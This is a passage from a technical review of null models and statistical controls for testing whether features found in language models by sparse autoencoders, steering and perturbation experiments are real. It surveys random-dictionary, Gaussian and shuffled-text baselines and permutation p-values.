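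The researchers introduced the soft-frozen variant because ordinary SAEs seem to learn in a similar way. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had not moved far. The researchers call this lazy training, and it is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding exact feature directions. But a soft-frozen SAE is far from random, and the researchers fitted every variant to real activations, so these experiments don't show what an entirely random dictionary can do.

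Korznikov and colleagues originally concluded in their abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they conclude only that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Their results support this narrower conclusion much better, because a metric that gives similar scores to good and bad dictionaries cannot show that either is bad.

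### Matching theorems and database entries

Other researchers have compared trained SAEs with dictionaries whose encoders are entirely random. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAEs to find corresponding items in different formal systems. One task is to take a theorem written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and find the same theorem in HOL Light, which uses a different notation. Their method works as follows:

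1. A language model, Gemma 2 9B, reads each item in context. An SAE with 131,072 latents encodes the activations, and the researchers average each latent's activity over the item's tokens.
2. They multiply each latent's average by $\log\frac{N}{1+n_f}$, where $N$ is the number of items and $n_f$ is the number that activate latent $f$. This gives rare latents more weight. If the logarithm is negative, they use zero.
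3. They rank the candidates by the cosine between their weighted lists of latents and that of the item to match.

The score is the average of one divided by the correct candidate's rank. It is 1 if the correct candidate always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

For the control, Yang and colleagues replaced the encoder with 131,072 random directions and left the other steps unchanged. They used one threshold for all the directions and set it so that the average number of active latents per token (122.6) was close to the SAE's (127.8). The table shows results for five of their tasks, with and without the weighting for rarity.

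| Task | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath (theorems) | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light (theorems) | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| NELL to DBpedia (database categories) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| Russian to English (conference terms) | 0.448 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

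With the weighting, the trained SAE was significantly better than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied with it on C# programs. The researchers had decided beforehand to keep the claim in their title only if the trained SAE won at least 12 of 16 comparisons. Without the weighting, the trained SAE did worse than the random dictionary on several tasks, including Metamath and all three tests with foreign-language terms.

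Without weighting, a few very common latents dominated the comparison. One, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of the tokens in a large text collection. It was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the correct matches that the researchers examined. Latents active on more than 1% of tokens contributed between 56% and 91% of the similarity, depending on the task. Weighting reduced their share to at most 6%. The trained SAE's advantage therefore comes from its rarer latents, such as one for floor and rounding operations. Weighting did not reliably help the random dictionary, so rarity alone does not make a direction useful.

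The researchers matched the average number of active latents but not how that number varies. The random dictionary had a median of only 50 active latents per token, and 11% of its directions were never active on the sample used to set the threshold. Since the method depends on rarity, this mismatch could account for part of the gap. A fairer control would give each random direction its own threshold, so that it is active as often as one of the SAE's latents.

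Yang and colleagues also tried whitening the raw activations, which uses only their mean and covariance. On the two tasks that match database categories, whitening did about as well as the SAE (0.989 and 0.964, against the SAE's 0.976 and 0.962). So the SAE's success on those tasks is not evidence of useful non-Gaussian structure, even though the SAE beat the random dictionary. Whitening did worse than the SAE on the theorem tasks, scoring 0.465 on Metamath and 0.786 on HOL Light, so the SAE's advantage there is more interesting.

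### Describing and predicting clinical trials

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) matched sparsity more strictly. The study compared an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to a random dictionary of the same size, using descriptions of clinical trials. For every token, it kept exactly the 24 most active latents from each dictionary.

One test used 1,000 clinical trials. Experts had labelled their eligibility criteria with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the latent that detected it best on half of the trials and measured that latent's F1 score on the other half. In a second test, one language model named each latent, and another tried to pick out the passages that activated it, using only the name. The harder version of this test included passages that activated the latent only weakly. Finally, Shen used the latents to predict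 whether a trial would be completed and how many participants it would enrol.

| Test | Trained SAE | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 |
| Average F1 over all attributes | 0.399 | 0.221 |
| Names that passed the standard test | 46% | 20% |
| Names that passed the harder test | 25% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy for completion | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Average error in participants, 107 latents each | 363 | 379 |
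| Average error in participants, 408 random latents | 363 | 361 |

The first result is the most convincing because experts chose the attributes without reference to either dictionary, and each attribute's best latent could be any latent in the dictionary. This result supports the concept claim for latents that reliably detect an attribute.

The naming test is a less fair comparison. The names in the table belong to latents that Shen had selected to predict completion. Shen chose the SAE latents from 1,520 candidates whose names had already passed a similar test on other passages, but chose the random dictionary's latents from all 38,115 directions that were active in 1 to 50% of the training trials, without screening their names first. The SAE's prescreening could explain some of the gap in the naming results.

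The two dictionaries predicted outcomes about equally well. Their difference in accuracy at predicting completion was within sampling error. The SAE predicted the number of participants slightly better when both used 107 latents, but the difference disappeared with 408 random directions. This task also leaves little room for improvement, since always guessing the median gives an average error of 382.

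### Why the results differ

The main results seem to conflict mainly because the studies randomise different things. The random dictionaries used by Shen and by Yang and colleagues resemble the frozen encoder used by Korznikov and colleagues, which also did worse than a trained SAE at Gemma's layer 12. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to matching the trained SAE in editing, but it has a fully trained encoder and a partly trained decoder.

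A broad category, such as a news topic, affects many tokens, so averaging over a text can reveal it even along a poorly chosen direction. Suppose the average activations for two topics are ten standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, and the noise is equal in every direction. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with that line, so the topics are about 0.9 standard deviations apart along that direction. A threshold halfway between them would classify about 67% of texts correctly. In the probing test, the frozen encoder's best latents averaged 64% and the trained SAE's 72%.

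Detecting a rare attribute, such as pregnancy, requires a more selective latent, and the F1 score penalises false alarms heavily. Suppose a latent detects 80% of the trials with an attribute and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, however common the attribute is. But if only 5% of trials have the attribute, most of the flagged trials are false alarms and the F1 score is 0.43. A dictionary of imprecise latents can therefore score well on one test and poorly on another.

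Tests that combine many latents also tend to favour random dictionaries. A classifier can combine 408 random directions into a useful signal even if none of them corresponds to anything a person could name. The editing benchmark can also draw on many latents together, because it learns which set to swap. Good results on such tests show that a dictionary has preserved information about the activations, but not that its individual latents are meaningful.

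Even if an SAE clearly outperforms a random dictionary, this does not show that its features reflect what the language model learned, because both dictionaries are tested on the same model. Some of the 58 attributes that the SAE detected may depend on single words, such as "pregnant", which an SAE could also detect in an untrained copy of Llama.

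## Perturbation experiments: does the model respond more to real directions?

Most of the tests of random dictionaries read information from a model's activations without changing what the model does with them. The exception was the editing benchmark, on which a partly random SAE could match a trained one. To test the use claim directly, researchers push an activation along a chosen direction, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the output changes. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so they compare the effect with that of pushes in other directions. The result has often depended on which comparison directions they chose.

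### Why correlations are not enough

Suppose a model stores the same number in two coordinates and computes its output from the second alone. The output correlates perfectly with both coordinates, but pushing the first changes nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give this example and prove a more general result. Let $f(x)$ be the output for an activation $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed activations, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Then

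$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1)$$

agrees with $f$ on all the observed activations but responds differently to a push along $\zeta$. No statistic of the observed activations and outputs, including kurtosis, can distinguish the two functions. The proof covers only pushes that leave the space spanned by the data. This was true of nearly all of a typical push in their experiments, which analysed at most eleven prompts at a time, but a million activations would usually fill the space.

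Correlations can also mislead in practice. Guo and colleagues predicted how removing single SAE latents would change the output of four language models. In the cases where the output changed, the model's gradient gave the right sign 91 to 97% of the time. A regression of the output on the latent's activity gave the right sign only 17 to 35% of the time, partly because it used only the activity at the last token and so predicted no change for latents active only at earlier tokens.

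Non-Gaussian activations add to the problem. If activations are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,f(x))=\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)],$$

so a regression on all the coordinates recovers the model's average gradient. For other distributions it need not. Rejecting the Gaussian null is therefore a reason to intervene on the model, because correlations become a less reliable guide to what it uses.

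### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstructions of them. The measure of harm was the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the replacement. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random vector at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The SAE's errors increased the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as these random errors, depending on the layer. SAEs seemed to make their mistakes in directions that mattered unusually much to the model.

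But the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, and activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a small push of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $d$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,d^\top G\,d,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose GPT-2 small ignored all but 170 of its 768 dimensions, responded equally to those 170, and had activations that varied only within them. An SAE's errors would probably lie there as well. A random error would have only 22% of its squared length there, so an SAE error of the same size would do about 4.5 times as much harm. Gurnee suggested an explanation of this kind but did not test it.

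### Matching the mean and covariance

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel instead used a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations. They were testing a theory about networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Features in such a network interfere slightly with one another, so later layers should suppress small perturbations. The output should then barely respond to a small perturbation, and one concentrated on a few features should overcome the suppression at a smaller size than one spread over many.

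They perturbed the last token of ten-token texts after the model's first layer. In one experiment they started from either a real activation or a Gaussian draw and pushed it in random directions. The KL divergence rose immediately when they started from a Gaussian draw, but when they started from a real activation it barely rose until the push had turned the vector by about 40 degrees. They called this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

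The other experiment started from real activations and varied the direction of the push. Pushing towards a real activation from another text changed the output sooner than pushing towards a Gaussian draw. Uniformly random directions had much less effect than either. This looked like evidence that the model responds more to real directions than their mean and covariance can explain.

### Removing the original activation from the baseline

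Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that experiment. Moving an activation $x$ towards a target $y$ means adding a multiple of $y-x$, which also subtracts part of $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, half of the perturbation's squared length comes from subtracting $x$. Adding an SAE direction usually doesn't subtract part of $x$, so comparing it with this baseline would be unfair.

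They therefore compared five kinds of direction. In the table, $x$ is the activation they perturbed, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are real activations from other positions, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are Gaussian draws with the mean and covariance of real activations. They scaled every direction to length one.

| Name | Direction |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Uniformly random |
| Gaussian difference | $g_1-x$ |
| Gaussian mixture | $g_1-g_2$ |
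| Real difference | $y_1-x$ |
| Real mixture | $y_1-y_2$ |

The study pushed activations halfway through GPT-2 small by lengths from 0 to 101 and averaged the resulting KL divergence over two million tokens. For scale, two real activations are about 82 apart on average. Real and Gaussian difference directions both changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, and real differences again had more effect than Gaussian ones, as in the earlier report. But real and Gaussian mixtures had almost the same effect, and both changed the output much more than isotropic directions did.

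In a note added to the earlier report, Heimersheim expresses less confidence in the result about directions and says that these baseline effects may largely explain it. How they would do so is less clear, because the real and Gaussian differences were both computed by subtracting the original activation. In the note, Heimersheim does not withdraw the result about plateaus.

Individual features may still be important even though the curves for mixtures are similar. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that the difference between two real activations combines a couple of hundred features, about half with a negative sign. A sum of so many features can behave much like a Gaussian draw even if the model responds strongly to each feature alone.

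SAE directions are a better test because each one is supposed to represent a single feature. All the kinds that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic directions. Some had more effect than Gaussian mixtures and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it used per token. Directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had more effect, but Daniel Lee notes in his forum write-up of the study (2024) that these directions might simply align better with the high-variance directions of the activations.

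The new baseline also resolved most of the puzzle about SAE errors. Errors along Gaussian mixtures generally did about as much harm as SAE errors of the same size, though the comparison varied from layer to layer. SAE errors still have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation. But this structure need not make SAE errors more harmful than Gaussian errors with the right covariance.

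### Synthetic activations built from SAE latents

A real activation contains a particular combination of features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether the combination matters by building artificial activations in three ways. Each began with the active latents of a real activation and kept their number and strengths:

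- **Random latents.** They replaced the active latents with randomly chosen ones.
- **Matched frequency.** They replaced each latent with one that is active about equally often.
- **Matched angles.** They replaced the strongest latent with one of similar frequency, at a typical angle to the original. They then chose the others to have the same angles to the new strongest latent as the original latents had to the old one.

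The experiments pushed real activations towards each kind of target in 100 steps and measured at which step the model's final-layer activation changed fastest. The table gives the average of this step for pushes of fixed length. It also gives the KS distance from the results for real targets, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and is zero if they are identical. In the last column, each step covered 1% of the distance to the target.

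| Target | Step of fastest change | KS distance, fixed steps | KS distance, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian draw | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Matched frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Matched angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, matching the angles made the artificial targets behave much more like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that real activations are not arbitrary collections of latents. But with proportional steps, targets made from random latents behaved slightly more like real targets than the other two artificial kinds. Part of the advantage of matching angles therefore came from placing the target at a more realistic distance. These perturbations also subtracted the original activation, as in the earlier report.

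Gaussian draws were the least like real targets in both versions, so the mean and covariance do not capture everything the model responds to. However, the artificial activations combined latents that might never occur together in text, so a target can resemble a real one in this test without representing any coherent combination of concepts.

The researchers then used the artificial activations as starting points. None had plateaus as flat as those around real activations. Plateaus around activations with matched angles were about as flat as those around Gaussian draws, and plateaus around activations with matched frequencies were less flat. SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so reconstruction error was not the main problem. The artificial activations did not reproduce which latents tend to occur together, which may be why their plateaus were weaker.

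A plateau can also come from the measurement. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for perturbations applied after the last layer, where no later layer can suppress them. They therefore relied on distances between final-layer activations. Heimersheim and Mendel had also seen the contrast between real and Gaussian starting points when using such distances, so KL divergence alone cannot explain the contrast.

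Training appears to produce the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) found that they emerge during training and become sharper in larger models. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced them in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect. This supports the claim that the plateaus are learned, but it doesn't identify any direction as a feature.

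### Single directions and mixtures in newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited sensitive directions with a test that depends less on how strongly the model responds to each one. They tested whether a perturbation along one candidate feature takes effect sooner than a perturbation split between two, as it should if later layers suppress small disturbances feature by feature.

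They turned an activation towards a direction $d_1$, a perpendicular direction $d_2$ or a mixture of the two until the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the sines of the angles needed for the single directions, and $r$ the sine for the mixture $\cos\varphi\,d_1+\sin\varphi\,d_2$. They fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{r\cos\varphi}{r_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{r\sin\varphi}{r_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

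When $p=2$, the thresholds trace an ellipse, and neither direction is special compared with mixtures of the two. When $p$ is larger, mixtures need a larger perturbation. If $r_1=r_2$, the sine needed for an even mixture is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times the sine needed for either direction alone, which gives the last column below.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Average $p$ | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
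|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for paired texts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. Each random difference averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations, so it is close to a Gaussian draw with the activations' covariance. This makes the random differences the most relevant control.

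Candidate features therefore stand out against a baseline much like the one that removed most of the 2024 effect. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, and with KL divergence as the measure. Rotating the directions towards random ones gradually brought $p$ back to 2. The effect is modest, but even along the true feature directions of an artificial network with known features, $p$ was only 3 to 3.4.

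In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that $p>2$ seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. A high exponent, like high kurtosis, is therefore not enough to show that a direction is a feature.

### Steering and shuffled labels

Researchers also change a model's behaviour by adding contrastive directions to its activations, which is called steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The contrastive directions clearly outperformed random directions of the same length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that changed unrelated outputs by a similar amount.

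Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that shuffling labels can leave much of a concept's direction in place, even though this control is meant to remove the concept while keeping the activations. They built a direction against flattery in Qwen3 14B from 128 pairs of examples and compared it with three kinds of control direction, 320 of each. For one kind, they shuffled the labels by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. They adjusted the strength of every direction so that all had nearly the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The real direction's average effect was 4.23.

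| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effects | Number above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The real direction passed the first two comparisons at the preset 1% level but failed the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. All four random-sign directions that beat it had cosines of at least 0.80 with it, so they were largely the same direction.

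To see why, let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ the unit vector along the average difference. With random signs, the component of the new average along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over the $n$ pairs. The whole vector has a typical length of $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt n$. The cosine therefore has a typical size of

$$A=\frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)} .$$

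The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more data does not make the shuffled directions unrelated to the real one. Here $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58. Failing the comparison is therefore weak evidence that the direction is unspecific. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend reporting, alongside the p-value, how closely the shuffled directions align with the real one.

### Sensitivity does not identify the concept

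Even a direction that beats every control may represent something other than what its name suggests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and add to activations to make a model perform it. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector would have looked specific to its task if compared only with a random direction (0.54 versus 0.18), but three structured comparison directions had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67.

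The study then changed which output label stood for which answer. The unmodified models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. Part of the effect stayed with the original label, so the vector did not simply represent the correct answer.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a similar problem for contrastive directions. Measured against random Gaussian directions of the same length, their average effect was 4.94 with the original answer format and 0.00 with the answers reversed. The directions worked again in two other formats, so they were not tied to the original labels alone. They may have pushed the model towards both an answer's meaning and its original label, in which case the two effects would cancel when the labels were reversed.

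If a model responds more strongly to changes along a learned direction than to changes along Gaussian directions, that is evidence that it treats the learned direction differently, which supports the claim that the model uses it. To find out which concept the direction represents, researchers also have to vary the texts and answer formats so that the expected results differ between the proposed concept and its alternatives.

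## Which null model each claim needs

Different claims about features need different structured nulls. To show that training created a feature, for example, researchers need a network without that training. To show that a feature depends on context, they need data in which each token has lost its context.

### Eight null models

| Null model | Keeps | Removes | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
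| Matched Gaussian | Mean and covariance | All other structure, and any link to the text | The activations have some further structure |
| Gaussian with real vector lengths | Mean, covariance and the spread of lengths | Special directions, and any link to the text | Some directions are special |
| Latents shuffled independently across tokens | How often and how strongly each latent is active | Which latents occur together, and where | The latents are related to each other or to the text |
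| Each activation replaced by its token's average | Which token occurs where | The effect of context on each token | The features depend on context |
| Shuffled text | Word frequencies | Word order and grammar | The features depend on word order |
| Random weights with matched norms | Text, architecture and the size of the weights | Everything the network learned | The learning claim |
| Partly trained network | Text, architecture and early learning | Later learning | Later training created or improved the features |
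| Random dictionary | The trained network and the text | The directions the SAE learned | The SAE's directions are better than arbitrary ones |

The score matters as much as the null. Comparing latents with a random dictionary on how well they match a topic can't test whether the network uses the latents. If the score instead measures how much pushing activations along a direction changes the network's output, a random dictionary can supply directions for comparison.

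### Nulls that replace the activations

The matched Gaussian needs only the Cholesky recipe given earlier. Researchers have used it on GPT-2 several times, and Giglemiani and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations.

To add real lengths, whiten each activation and record its length, $r_i=\|L^{-1}(x_i-\hat\mu)\|$, where $LL^\top=\hat\Sigma$. Then draw a vector $u_i$ of independent standard normal numbers and compute

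$$\tilde x_i=\hat\mu+r_i\,L\,\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}.$$

Each surrogate has the whitened length of a real activation but points in a random direction. The covariance still matches on average, because the squared whitened lengths average to the number of dimensions. This null would reproduce the excess kurtosis of 73.5 in the earlier example of stretched Gaussian vectors, so unequal lengths alone would no longer pass for features in a kurtosis test against it. Liu and Han dealt with the same problem by scaling all activations to one length before running ICA.

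We can build the next null from an SAE's latents by recording each latent's value at every token, shuffling each latent's values in its own random order, and adding up the latents' directions weighted by the shuffled values. Each latent keeps its frequency and kurtosis, but the combinations of latents become arbitrary. No published study appears to have used exactly this null. Giglemiani and colleagues came closest by replacing a real activation's latents with others of similar frequency.

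Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, used a milder shuffle on five language models. They measured how many tokens in a row a latent stays active, which tends to increase with depth. A latent that is active more often has longer runs by chance, so they shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps each latent's frequency but destroys the order. Most of the increase with depth disappeared after the shuffle, so frequency alone could not explain the increase.

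The token-average null replaces each activation at the chosen layer with the average activation for that token. The averages should come from other texts, because a token that occurs only once would otherwise keep its original activation, including all the information about its context. Averaging produces only one null data set. To get many, researchers can instead randomly swap activations between occurrences of the same token. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers might then receive the activation of "bank" from a sentence about loans.

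*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) makes the related assumption that an activation resembles the one the network computes for the same token alone. It reports that single tokens were enough to activate 76% of the features it examined. Many features would therefore probably still appear under the token-average null.

### Nulls that change the text, the network or the dictionary

The effect of shuffling text depends on how far the words can move. Shuffling within a sentence keeps its vocabulary and usually its topic, while shuffling across documents destroys both. Either way, the network receives text unlike its training data, so a difference between the results on real and shuffled text may partly reflect how the network handles nonsense.

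Several studies have used shuffled text to examine the geometry of activations. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the full stop at the end of every sequence when shuffling the words. The last token is then always the same, so differences in its activation must come from what precedes it. A single random order can be unrepresentative, so *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) averages its results over 20 shuffles.

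Researchers can test the learning claim with random weights of matched norms, using the fully randomised version of Heap and colleagues' procedure.

A partly trained network is an earlier checkpoint. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) follows three Pythia models through training and measures the intrinsic dimension of their activations on ordinary and shuffled text. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary. By the end of training, it differed much more between layers for ordinary text than for shuffled text. Using earlier checkpoints and shuffled text together as nulls shows when the network begins to treat ordered text differently.

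Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small transformer on artificial sentences in which hidden symbols governed spans of 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, much as a topic governs a paragraph. At different checkpoints, they measured how similar activations were at positions a given distance apart. Similarity over longer distances appeared in stages as the network learned the symbols for longer spans. But activations in the same text were already similar at every distance before training, because untrained attention spreads almost evenly over the context and adds the context's average to each activation. A latent that stays active throughout a sentence is therefore not, by itself, evidence of learning.

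Checkpoints from one training run are not independent draws, so we can use them to plot a curve over time but not to compute a p-value. Computing one would require many separate training runs, each stopped at the same point.

Researchers can build a random dictionary by drawing directions with the same covariance as the activations and giving each direction its own threshold. Korznikov and colleagues drew their directions this way, using a covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens.

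*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps the SAE's directions but randomly reassigns the coefficients among them, using the same reassignment for every input. The reassignment made reconstructions much worse in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, although the number and size of the coefficients stayed the same. This null is too easy to beat, because training fits each direction to its own coefficient, so the reassignment would also ruin the reconstructions of an SAE trained on Gaussian noise.

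### The Dead Salmons test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that this correction solves only the easy cases. In the harder cases, a method does far better than chance on a trained network, but equally well on a random one.

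The paper's remedy is to run the entire method on the real system and on $B$ null systems. If $T$ is the real score and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the null scores, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the real system is one more draw from the family of null systems. If so, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, and the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the real system. Without it, a test with only five null systems could return a p-value of zero.

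The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of null systems, $B$. It is 0.05 with 19 null systems, as in the surrogate tests that Schreiber and Schmitz describe, and 0.0099 with 100. The guarantee holds for any $B$, but a small $B$ makes it harder to detect a real difference.

The paper includes three experiments with 100 null systems each:

- **Sentiment.** Simple classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in networks with random weights.
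- **Parts of speech.** Classifiers predicted whether words were nouns, verbs and so on. Only BERT's middle layers significantly beat the random networks.
- **Place names.** A linear model predicted latitude and longitude from activations in Pythia 160M. The null systems kept the trained embeddings and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the last random layer. In the trained network's final layers, the prediction was about 25 standard deviations better than in the null systems.

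These experiments used classifiers trained with labels, which take little time to refit. But Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so training one on a single layer of each of 99 random networks would take almost 1,200 hours.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers claim that the latents in a middle layer track the topics of sentences, such as law, cooking or football. (The numbers in this example are invented.) They take 10,000 sentences that people have sorted into 20 topics and split them in half so that no article contributes to both halves. For each topic, they use the first half to choose the latent whose average activity best separates that topic from the rest. On the second half, they measure the probability that this latent is more active in a sentence on the topic than in one on another topic. Guessing gives 0.5. The score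 $T$ is the average of these probabilities over all 20 topics, and the trained network scores 0.86.

They then compute the score for 99 draws from each of four nulls. The last column measures effect size as $(T-\bar T)/(1-\bar T)$, where $\bar T$ is the average null score. This is how far the real latents move from the average null score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the total distance.

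| Null model | Average score | Standard deviation | Null scores of at least 0.86 | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 72% |
| Random weights with matched norms | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 46% |
| Activations swapped between occurrences of a token | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 30% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0.85 | 0.01 | 17 | 0.18 | 7% |

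The Gaussian null gives the largest effect but is the least informative. Its surrogates are unrelated to any sentence, so they score at chance regardless of which features the SAE learns. Rejecting this null shows only that the activations are related to the text.

Rejecting the random-weight null supports the learning claim, and rejecting the swapped null shows that the latents use context. To claim both, the researchers need to reject both nulls, and the p-value for the combined claim is the larger of the two. They don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because requiring a second rejection can only make a false claim less likely to pass. They would need a correction if they tried several nulls and reported only the one they could reject.

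The shuffled sentences score almost as well as the real ones, so there is no sign that the latents depend on word order. This would count against a claim that they represent who did what to whom, but not against the claim about topics, because a shuffled sentence about a trial is still recognisably about a trial.

The effect size also matters because 99 draws cannot give a p-value below 0.01. Three of the nulls give this p-value, although the real network's lead over them ranges from 0.06 to 0.36. The number of standard deviations is not a good substitute because it also depends on how much the null scores vary. The lead of 0.06 over the swapped null is six standard deviations, but it would be 60 if the null scores varied a tenth as much.

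The swapped null also takes little compute, because it doesn't need a new SAE. An SAE encodes each activation separately, and swapping activations within a data set only changes where they occur, so retraining the SAE would change nothing except the randomness of training. Researchers can keep the SAE, swap its recorded latent values between occurrences of each token, and repeat only the choice and scoring of latents. Nulls that use random weights or shuffled text change the activations themselves, so they need new SAEs.

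### Correcting for many latents

The layer's score does not show which latents track topics, so suppose the researchers also test 1,000 latents individually, each on the topic it detected best in the first half of the sentences. They use the swapped null because it preserves each latent's identity, whereas a random network has no particular counterpart to, for example, latent 412.

If none of the 1,000 latents used context, about ten would still have a p-value of 0.01 or below by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level, each latent would need a p-value of 0.00005 or below, which requires at least 19,999 null draws.

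The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among the latents that pass:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $qk/m$, where $q$ is the target rate.
3. Accept the first $k$ latents.

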